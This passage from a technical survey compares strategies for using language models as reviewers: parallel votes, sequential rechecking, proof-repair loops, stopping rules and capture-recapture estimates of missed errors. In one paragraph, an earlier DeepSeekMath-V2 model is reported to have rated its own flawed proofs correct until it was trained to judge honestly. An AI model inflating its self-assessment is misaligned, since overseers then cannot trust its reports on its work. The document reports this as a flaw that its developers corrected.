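The format of the answer can also make a review more thorough. Pandit and colleagues compared asking models directly for the first wrong step with asking them to label every step, then taking the first one labeled wrong. Labeling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 on this task from 52.5 to 62.8 and gpt-oss-20B's from 45.3 to 57.8, but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. It is therefore worth testing the format on the model that will do the review.

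In most experiments on solving problems, longer reasoning did better than voting. *L1* (2025), which trains models to reason to a chosen length, found that voting helped but was almost always worse than longer reasoning at the same token budget. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks with many sequential steps. Voting over short answers from Gemma 3 models brought only a marginal gain, far less than reasoning did with the same number of tokens. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a theoretical argument, with experiments on graph problems, that one long chain of reasoning can do as well as exponentially many short ones.

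The advantage of longer work by one reviewer is easiest to understand when each step needs the result of the last. If a conclusion takes 50 such steps and every short attempt stops after ten, no vote among the short attempts will reach it. Tracing a value through a dozen functions is a review task of this kind. I expect separate reviews to do relatively better at finding unrelated mistakes in a long manual, because finding one doesn't depend on finding another.

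Longer work also stops helping at some point. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave agents search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, and prompted any agent that tried to finish early to continue until it had used a set number of tokens. Accuracy usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, though for some agents it fluctuated or fell from the start. Agents also failed some problems on a larger token budget that they had solved on a smaller one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated history and to random variation, since each budget began with a new run. These results are a reason to raise a reviewer's effort setting but still let it choose when to stop, although the tasks tested were not reviews.

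### Going over an unchanged artifact again

Song's second rounds, described earlier, added far more false findings than real ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification*, got a better result from repeated review of mathematical solutions. Their method has four steps:

1. Five verifiers separately look for the first wrong step, or answer that there is none.
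2. Each verifier receives its own previous answer and reasoning, but nobody else's, and checks the solution again.
3. After every round, a program takes a majority vote.
4. The process stops when the majority answer has stayed the same for three rounds without losing support, or after ten rounds.

On ProcessBench, the balanced F1 scores were:

| Model | One review | Vote of five | Debate among five | Repeated rechecking by five |
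|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |

This is a reviewing task, so it is directly relevant. Two features of the design probably helped. Each verifier gives one location, so another round can change the answer but not add to a list. The prompt also presents the earlier answer as coming from a "first verifier" who may be wrong, and Tsui's experiments suggest that models correct an error more readily when it isn't presented as their own.

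But the comparison favors rechecking in two ways. Rechecking uses 15 to 50 calls, compared with five for the vote and ten for the debate. Its later rounds also use a stricter prompt, which tells the model to report any error, "no matter how minor". The five voters never received that instruction. If a model passes nearly everything, the stricter prompt alone could raise its balanced F1. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 6.4 with one review to 35.5 with rechecking, while the vote scored 5.1. A fairer test would give the strict prompt to 15 or more independent voters. Rechecking does seem to help by itself, since repeated checks by a single verifier brought the last model in the table to roughly 55, above the score for the vote of five.

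For lists of findings in real code, the closest test is by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*. They took 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug and compared a single review with a Reflexion agent, which reviews the change, looks for bugs it missed, and refines its comments. A judge model sorted the comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. The published percentages imply these counts:

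| Model | Method | Known bugs found | Noise comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One review | 47 | ≈220 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reflexion | 57 | ≈380 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | One review | 32 | ≈230 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Reflexion | 48 | ≈790 | 5.7% |

Each additional bug came with about 16 more noise comments for GPT-5.2 and about 35 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.2's F1 still rose because the agent made about 1,120 comments instead of 1,320. Most of the missing comments were valid suggestions about other matters, which F1 counts as errors. A team that wants to catch serious bugs might accept this tradeoff with the larger model, but probably not with the smaller one. Pereira and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 mini has trouble determining that there is nothing more to find. They did not compare the agent with several independent reviews, so it may have found more bugs only because it used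 more compute.

### Refining one answer

The strongest published claim for sequential work concerns solving problems. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on competition mathematics and graduate science questions. Each model wrote three, six or nine solutions to a problem, either independently or in sequence. In a sequence, the model saw its previous reasoning before each new attempt and was told to look for gaps and errors. Sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. The largest gap was 76.7% for sequential attempts against 30.0% for parallel ones, when Qwen3-235B made six attempts at each problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

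Both conditions had the same total token budget, but each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a hard contest problem. A parallel attempt that reached the limit was lost, while the next attempt in a sequence could continue from where the last one stopped. Six sequential attempts are therefore close to one solution of up to 24,576 tokens, and the result is partly due to longer reasoning working better than short reasoning. The budget also counts only the tokens the model writes, not the earlier attempts that each later one has to read.

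The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The two AIME sets have 30 problems each, so a gap of 3.3 points is one problem. The paper's tables disagree in places. With six attempts by gpt-oss-120B on the 2024 AIME, the sequence scores 66.7% and the vote 56.7% in one table, but in another table no method of combining the sequential answers scores above 56.7%.

Even a large advantage in solving might not carry over to reviewing. A contest problem has one answer, so it helps if each attempt moves closer to it, but a review has to cover many separate errors, and a second attempt that closely resembles the first will find the same ones. Sharma and Chopra found a hint of this in jokes written by gpt-oss-120B. The sequential jokes used a richer vocabulary, but the parallel ones differed more in content.

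### New evidence between rounds

A test result can change a reviewer's judgment by providing evidence that another reading can't. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that revision is more reliable when an outside check determines whether a correction is needed and helps locate the problem.

A repair can also supply new evidence. In `business_days`, the two errors cancel for a range from Monday to Saturday, and the function correctly returns 5. After someone changes `day < end` to `day <= end`, the same range returns 6. The test that used to pass now fails, which leads the next reviewer to the Saturday error. That round has a better chance of finding the error than the first did, even with the same model and prompt.

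The evidence has to bear on the disputed point, though. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models reviewed short programs with and without the results of running the examples in the written requirement. Including the results lowered the share of correct programs rejected by only 1.5 points, from 16.0% to 14.4%, and lowered the share of buggy programs accepted by 0.5 points. With corrected labels, the drop in rejections of correct programs shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. The examples cover ordinary inputs, while many disputes concerned unusual ones, such as very large integers or non-ASCII text. There was also little room for improvement on buggy programs, since the reviewers accepted only about 1% of them anyway.

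More complete evidence seems to help reviewers more. The same paper cites an experiment in which six reviewers received the official test results for a coding agent's patches. Five of the six then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. In another experiment it cites, telling two models only that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

Tests can also mislead, especially if a model wrote them. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a solution that passed the public and hidden tests of a programming problem but failed generated tests based on an unreliable reference program. Such false failures led two existing correction methods to make needless repairs on many problems, and the code from one of them stayed less accurate than the original. Estimating how reliable the tests are before acting on them reduced these repairs considerably.

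Some errors are harder to fix than others, even with accurate feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models often fixed syntax errors and crashes after seeing test reports, but had much more trouble with faulty logic and slow algorithms. The model has to find the cause of a wrong output itself, whereas a crash report usually includes the line where the program failed.

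### Parallel reviews inside a repair loop

Systems that write proofs combine both schedules: several reviews check each draft in parallel, and the next draft depends on what they find. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a fairly simple version:

1. The model writes a proof.
2. It reviews and improves the proof with a new reasoning budget.
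3. A verifier goes through the proof and reports critical errors and gaps in the argument.
4. An optional check removes mistaken entries from the report.
5. The model revises the proof, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times.

The second step again extends the model's reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and nearly always used them all on the first draft.

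The five final checks are parallel reviews with a one-flag rule. This rule tends to reject sound proofs, but that does less harm in a loop than in a single round of review, because a false alarm leads to another revision instead of a final rejection.

Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. When the same models wrote 32 solutions and picked the best themselves, they scored between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang don't report how much compute their system used or how often they restarted it, so the comparison doesn't control for compute. When an outside group ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

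*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a much larger loop. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, or 4,096 reviews before the first repair. In every round, the system takes the 64 best proofs and selects eight reviews of each, preferably ones that report a problem. It writes one revised proof for each selected review. The loop ends when a proof passes all 64 reviews, or after 16 rounds. The model solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition completely and the other with minor errors.

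The developers also found that when an earlier version of the model wrote and judged a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. They had to train the model to assess its own work honestly.

Both systems show that review can guide repair, but they are scored on problems solved. A verifier that names the wrong flaw may still prompt a rewrite that fixes the real one, so neither result measures how complete the verifier's list of errors is.

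Fixes can also break correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the proposed fix passed the tests in 93.1% of the reviews that correctly rejected a buggy program. When reviewers rejected a correct program, 28.9% of their fixes broke it or failed to run. The effect of fixes on a project therefore depends on how much of its code is already correct.

### Conditions for a useful further round

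Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, turns this into an exact condition. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the round, c the share of wrong answers that the round corrects, and γ (gamma) the share of right answers that it spoils. The round improves the total if:

c > γ × p / (1 − p)

If 75% of answers are already right, a review round raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the ratio must exceed 19. This explains much of the early failure of self-correction. In the 2024 report by Jie Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 started with 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right, so only nine answers could improve, and it ended with 183. When the researchers used the answer key to leave correct answers alone, the total rose to 195.

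For the code fixes above, the condition is easy to meet. Reviewers rejected about 99% of buggy programs and fixed 93% of those, so c is about 0.92. They wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs and broke 28.9% of those, so γ is about 0.017. Applying every fix would therefore help unless more than about 98% of the programs were already correct. These were short programs, mostly with planted bugs, and the rates would probably be less favorable in real projects.

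The same accounting works for a list of findings if somebody scores each candidate before and after the round. The strong reviewer in the earlier example judges 21 of 25 candidates correctly, so the ratio of correct to wrong judgments is 5.25. If another round spoils a tenth of the correct judgments, it must fix more than half of the wrong ones to break even, which is difficult without new information.

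So a further round should help when many judgments are still wrong, when it adds something the first round lacked, and when the reviewer may withdraw findings or add none. The evidence partly supports this:

| Further round | What was new | What the reviewer had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, second review | Earlier questions, sometimes with answers | Find new errors | Slightly more real errors, many more false ones |
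| Pereira and colleagues | Nothing | Find missed bugs and refine comments | More bugs, much more noise |
| Kwon | Another model's list, in one version | Keep, correct, drop or add findings | A few more defects, not significant |
| Guo and colleagues | Nothing | Recheck one answer | Higher balanced F1 |
| Huang and Yang | A repaired proof | Accept it or report errors | More problems solved |

New information seems useful but not essential, because Guo's verifiers improved without any. Letting a reviewer revise its comments isn't enough, since the Reflexion agent could do so and still became noisier. In both of the rounds that added the most noise, the reviewer had instructions to find more errors. These experiments differ in models, tasks and scoring, so the pattern is only suggestive.

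Starting accuracy also seems to matter. Guo and colleagues gained 18 points over a plain vote with the lowest-scoring model in their ProcessBench comparison above, and 3 points with GPT-4o, which scored highest. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found a related problem in loops where a model checks and corrects its own solutions. The loops corrected more solutions than they broke, but the models became worse at recognizing the correct solutions that remained. An outside test that stops the loop as soon as a solution passes would avoid some of this damage.

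## How many reviews to buy and when to stop

A team can spend its review budget on more reviews, longer reviews, or checks on particular findings. The best choice depends partly on whether the team is short of money or time and, after the first two reviews, on which findings are still undecided.

### Equal calls, equal tokens and equal waiting time

Suppose an artifact is 20,000 tokens long, a short review writes 8,000 tokens and a long one writes 24,000. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, four possible purchases compare as follows:

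| Purchase | Calls | Tokens written | Tokens written one after another | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three short reviews in parallel | 3 | 24,000 | 8,000 | $0.72 |
| Three short rounds | 3 | 24,000 | 24,000 | slightly over $0.72 |
| One long review | 1 | 24,000 | 24,000 | $0.56 |
| Three long reviews in parallel | 3 | 72,000 | 24,000 | $1.68 |

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the minimum waiting time by counting the tokens written one after another. For parallel reviews, that count is the length of the longest review.

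With an equal number of calls, we can compare three short parallel reviews with three short sequential rounds, and the parallel reviews finish in a third of the time. With equal tokens, the alternative to three short reviews is one long review, which spends fewer tokens on input because it reads the artifact only once. With equal waiting time, the alternative to one long review is three long parallel reviews, or thirty if the team can pay for them. Parallel reviews therefore have the advantage when waiting time is equal, but longer reasoning often does better when tokens are equal. For example, Sharma and Chopra gave both schedules the same 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per graduate science question, and sequential attempts scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher, though they would also have taken longer.

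Many experiments give each method the same number of calls but don't match the number of tokens. Song compared a mixed pair of reviewers with two Opus reviews, using two calls for each pair. The mixed pair found 21 more errors, but Song had token counts only for the Gemini reviews, so it is unknown whether the mixed pair also used more tokens.

Sequential work can still finish sooner if it uses far fewer tokens. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a method that refines one answer until a small controller stops it, after 2.7 attempts on average. In one test on the 2024 AIME, the method took 10.38 hours and scored 90.0%, while a vote over 20 answers took 11.85 hours and scored 90.6%. Twenty parallel answers save no time if the hardware can't run them all at once.

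A shared token limit doesn't guarantee equal cost either. Yang and colleagues capped two methods at four times the tokens of a single answer. In the parallel method, a model wrote three answers and then chose one. In the sequential method, it criticized its answer and revised it, but stopped if it found nothing wrong. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 with the parallel method for $0.176 each, and 48 with the sequential method for $0.096. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer each, for $0.103. It is worth checking the price of one review from a better model before buying several from a cheap one.

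Choosing among results also costs money. Across five models, having each model judge its three answers gave 186 correct submissions out of 292. A majority vote over the same answers gave 182 and cost 12% to 21% less. The difference in accuracy was not significant.

### What remains open after two reviews

Under a 2-of-3 rule for verdicts, the third review is unnecessary if the first two agree. If each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, the first two agree in 68% of cases. Running the third review only when the first two disagree reduces the average number of reviews from 3 to 2.32 without changing any result. However, in the other 32% of cases the user waits for two rounds of review instead of one.

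*EMS* (2026) gives the general rule for votes among several answers, which is to stop when the remaining voters can no longer change the winner. For one finding under a k-of-n rule, with m reports after t reviews, the conditions are:

accept now if m ≥ k

reject now if m + (n − t) < k

This certainty comes late in a large panel. With 16 votes, the outcome cannot be certain before the eighth, as *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) points out. *BARS* (2026) describes a looser rule that stops when a fixed number of consecutive answers are identical. This rule can stop much earlier, but it can also stop on a mistake that most runs share.

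A list of findings rarely settles all at once. Take the earlier example of strong reviewers, with 5 real errors and 20 possible false findings. After two reviews, the expected counts are:

| Reports so far | Real errors | False findings | Status under 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.8 | 0.2 | Accepted |
| One | 2.4 | 3.6 | Open |
| None | 0.8 | 16.2 | Can't reach two reports |

The chance that at least one finding is open is above 99.9%, so a team will almost always have something left to decide. But only the six open findings can change the result. A third full review is an inefficient way to settle them, because the reviewer may not look at the relevant lines. A team can instead ask a fresh session about each open finding directly.

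Suppose the validator is right 80% of the time about any stated finding, as in the earlier example, or about 90% of the time with a majority of three independent votes:

| Third step | Real errors kept | False findings kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 3.24 | 0.56 | 85% | 65% | 0.74 |
| One question per open finding | 3.72 | 0.92 | 80% | 74% | 0.77 |
| Three votes per open finding | 3.95 | 0.57 | 87% | 79% | 0.83 |

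The questions can't find the 0.8 real errors that both reviewers missed. A third full review would find about 0.5 of those 0.8 errors, but the 2-of-3 rule would discard them because each would have only one report. A full review is therefore worth more when single reports can go to validation than when the vote is final.

In `business_days`, suppose both reviewers report the Saturday error and only one reports the TypeError. Their agreement settles the Saturday error. Asking the validator about the TypeError should lead it to the line that rules that error out. Neither step will add the early end of the loop to the final list, even if the third reviewer notices it, or re-examine a false finding that both reviewers reported.

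Asking questions can cost more than running another review. If six fresh sessions each read the 20,000-token artifact to answer one question, the reading alone costs $0.48, compared with $0.24 for a third short review. Sending only the relevant code costs less but may leave out the line that disproves a finding. Asking all six questions in one session also costs less, but one answer can then influence the next.

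Reviewers asked a direct question can also agree on something false. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, even though some had been told to attack the claim. A single test refuted it. Checks that run code can also make mistakes. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a program ran the fix that came with each rejection, and reversed the rejection if the fix changed nothing or failed the tests. This corrected 54 of 195 false rejections, but also reversed 19 correct ones.

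The program should treat a failed check as missing, not as a "no". In the programming tests by Yang and colleagues, judges often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available answer in those cases raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 437 out of 500 without using more compute.

### Where one more check can change the vote

An extra check after a vote can change the result only if the vote is close. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tested this on 3,241 programs that seven models had written for short programming problems. Seven other models judged each program without running it, and the majority decided whether to call it correct. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the first 20% of the problem's tests.

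If s of k judges vote "correct", the margin is:

margin = |2s − k|

Replacing one vote changes s by at most one. With an odd number of judges, this can reverse the result only if the margin is one vote, which is a 4–3 split in a panel of seven. Only 16.2% of the programs had such a split, and running the tests for the others could not change any decision.

The majority was right on 62.1% of the close votes, compared with 82.4% of all votes. Letting the tests replace one majority vote in these close votes raised overall accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. Checking the same number of programs at random gave only 82.74%. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors had wider margins, so replacing a single vote could not correct them.

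The tests alone scored 87.60% and the best judge alone 87.16%, so a team that could identify the best judge would do better without the panel. Skipping tests also saved little time, since a test run took 49 milliseconds and a judge's answer 5.72 seconds. The method makes more sense when the check is expensive, such as an hour of an expert's time. The tests were also part of the full suite that defined the right answer, so unlike other checks, they could never reject a program that the suite accepted.

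After a 2-of-3 vote on findings, this means checking the findings that one or two reviews reported before those that all three reported. A third ordinary review can't remove a finding that two reviews have already reported, but a check can if its result replaces one of those reports.

A check can also make close votes worse. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) used panels of seven answers from one model and marked each answer as correct or incorrect with the answer key. A verdict from another model then replaced one of the seven marks at random. For panels with a one-vote margin, the change in accuracy is:

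gain = 4/7 × [P(3 correct) × P(check right | 3 correct) − P(4 correct) × P(check wrong | 4 correct)]

The factor 4/7 is the chance that the replaced vote belongs to the majority, since replacing a minority vote changes nothing. The first product covers wrong majorities that the check corrects, and the second covers correct majorities that it overturns. The formula simplifies to:

gain = 4/7 × (check's accuracy on close votes − majority's accuracy on close votes)

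The check's overall accuracy doesn't appear in it. Shu's four experiments show why this matters:

| Panel | Check | Check, overall | Check, close votes | Majority, close votes | Gain on close votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86% | 86% | 44% | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mathematics | GPT-4o mini | 63% | 55% | 75% | −11.2 points |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, programming | GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 36% | 79% | −24.5 points |
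| Doubao 1.5 Lite, programming | GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 67% | +17.5 points |

GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall as the panel it was checking, but it caused the largest loss. The size of that loss is very uncertain because the experiment had only 14 close votes, from nine problems. Shu also tried five ways of building a check from the panel's own model, including a majority vote over 17 further answers, and none gave a reliable gain.

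The harm depends on the form of the vote. When the check in the second experiment contributed its own answer instead of a verdict, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant. A weak model's wrong answer often matches no other answer, so it rarely wins. In code review, verdicts and yes-or-no questions about findings have only two possible answers, so every wrong answer adds a vote to the wrong side. A validator should therefore be tested on disputed findings as well as on an ordinary sample.

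### When repeated checks lower precision

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied how to divide a budget between producing candidates and checking them. The candidates were solutions, but the same formula applies to findings that go to a validator. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, T the share of correct ones that the check accepts, and F the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If the system submits a random accepted candidate, its chance of success with N candidates is:

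success = [pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)] × [1 − (1 − pT − (1 − p)F)^N]

The second factor is the chance that the check accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the precision of the accepted candidates, which more candidates can't improve. Iyengar calls it the precision ceiling. Taking a majority of k checks instead of a single check lowers the ceiling if:

F with k checks / F with one check > T with k checks / T with one check

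In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of candidates are correct, and a check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 47% of the wrong ones. The rate for wrong candidates is that high because six in ten of them look convincing, and those pass three times out of four. The ceiling is then 56%. With many repeated checks, the convincing wrong candidates almost always pass, so F, the share of wrong candidates accepted, rises to 60% and the ceiling falls to 50%.

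Iyengar tested the condition on published verdicts from eight judge models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's vote with a majority of nine votes raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition holds, but final accuracy barely changed (−0.3 to +0.1 points). On graduate science questions, using nine votes cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

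The best way to split a fixed budget between candidates and checks differed between the two tests. Using one check per candidate came within 0.1 points of the best split on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on the science questions. Using nine fell 1.7 points short on MATH-500 and 3.8 on the science questions, partly because the extra checks left less of the budget for candidates. Iyengar's method, which chose the split using a labeled sample of other problems, fell less than 0.1 points short on both tests.

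A review team could run a similar pilot on artifacts with known errors and measure how often repeated validation changes a decision and whether the change is right. Using the pilot to decide how many reviews to buy should be more reliable than adopting a fixed number, such as the five reports after which Zeng's gains leveled off. Iyengar's cost model adds up the time of every call, so a team that runs calls in parallel has to account for waiting time separately.

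### Estimating the errors that remain

Unlike these rules, capture-recapture estimates how many errors the reviewers missed. It does this from the overlap between the errors found in two reviews. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the version for proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya in 1975.

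Suppose a text has N errors and two reviewers find them independently with catch rates r₁ and r₂. They find n₁ = r₁N and n₂ = r₂N errors on average, and share m = r₁r₂N. It follows that:

n₁n₂ / m = (r₁N × r₂N) / (r₁r₂N) = N

Song planted 150 errors and compared two models' reviews. Opus found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. Estimating the total from the overlap gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, which would suggest that about 17 remained.

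The estimate is too low because the two reviewers tended to find the same errors. Opus found 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found, or 55%, and the formula uses this as Opus's catch rate for all errors. Its actual rate was lower, at 37%, because the errors that GPT-5.4 found were easier than average.

Unequal difficulty alone can cause this. In the earlier example, half of the 100 errors have a catch rate of 0.9 and half have a catch rate of 0.3. Each review finds 60 errors on average, and two reviews have 45 in common, so the estimate is 80 errors instead of 100. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same problem in medical records, where some people are more likely than others to appear on every list.

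False findings push the estimate up instead, because they lengthen each list but rarely appear in both. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct, false items in the second list multiply the estimate by one over the second list's precision. For the strong reviewers in the earlier example, each list has about five findings and two lists share about two, so the estimate is 12.5 for an artifact with 5 real errors. The findings therefore need to be validated before the overlap is counted.

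More reviewers allow better models. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists models that let bugs differ in difficulty, testers differ in skill, or both. You can't tell from only two lists whether they are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives a minimum of four inspectors.

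With only two or three model reviews, it makes sense to treat a capture-recapture estimate based on validated findings as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a reason to keep looking, but neither a low estimate nor a review that adds little, like the third model's in Song's comparison, is a reason to stop.

For the same reason, several reviewers finding no errors is only weak evidence that none remain. With catch rates of 0.9 for easy errors and 0.3 for hard ones, three reviews miss about 17 of the 100 errors, nearly all of them hard. Someone who assumed the average rate of 0.6 for every error would expect them to miss about 6.

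*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity for the share of unflagged work that is still faulty:

faulty share of unflagged work = faulty share of all work × (1 − recall) / (1 − share flagged)

In Dong's experiment, 42% of the programs were faulty. Of the 203 programs that none of the eight readings flagged, 77 (38%) were faulty, so eight readings without a flag lowered the chance of a fault by only about four percentage points.
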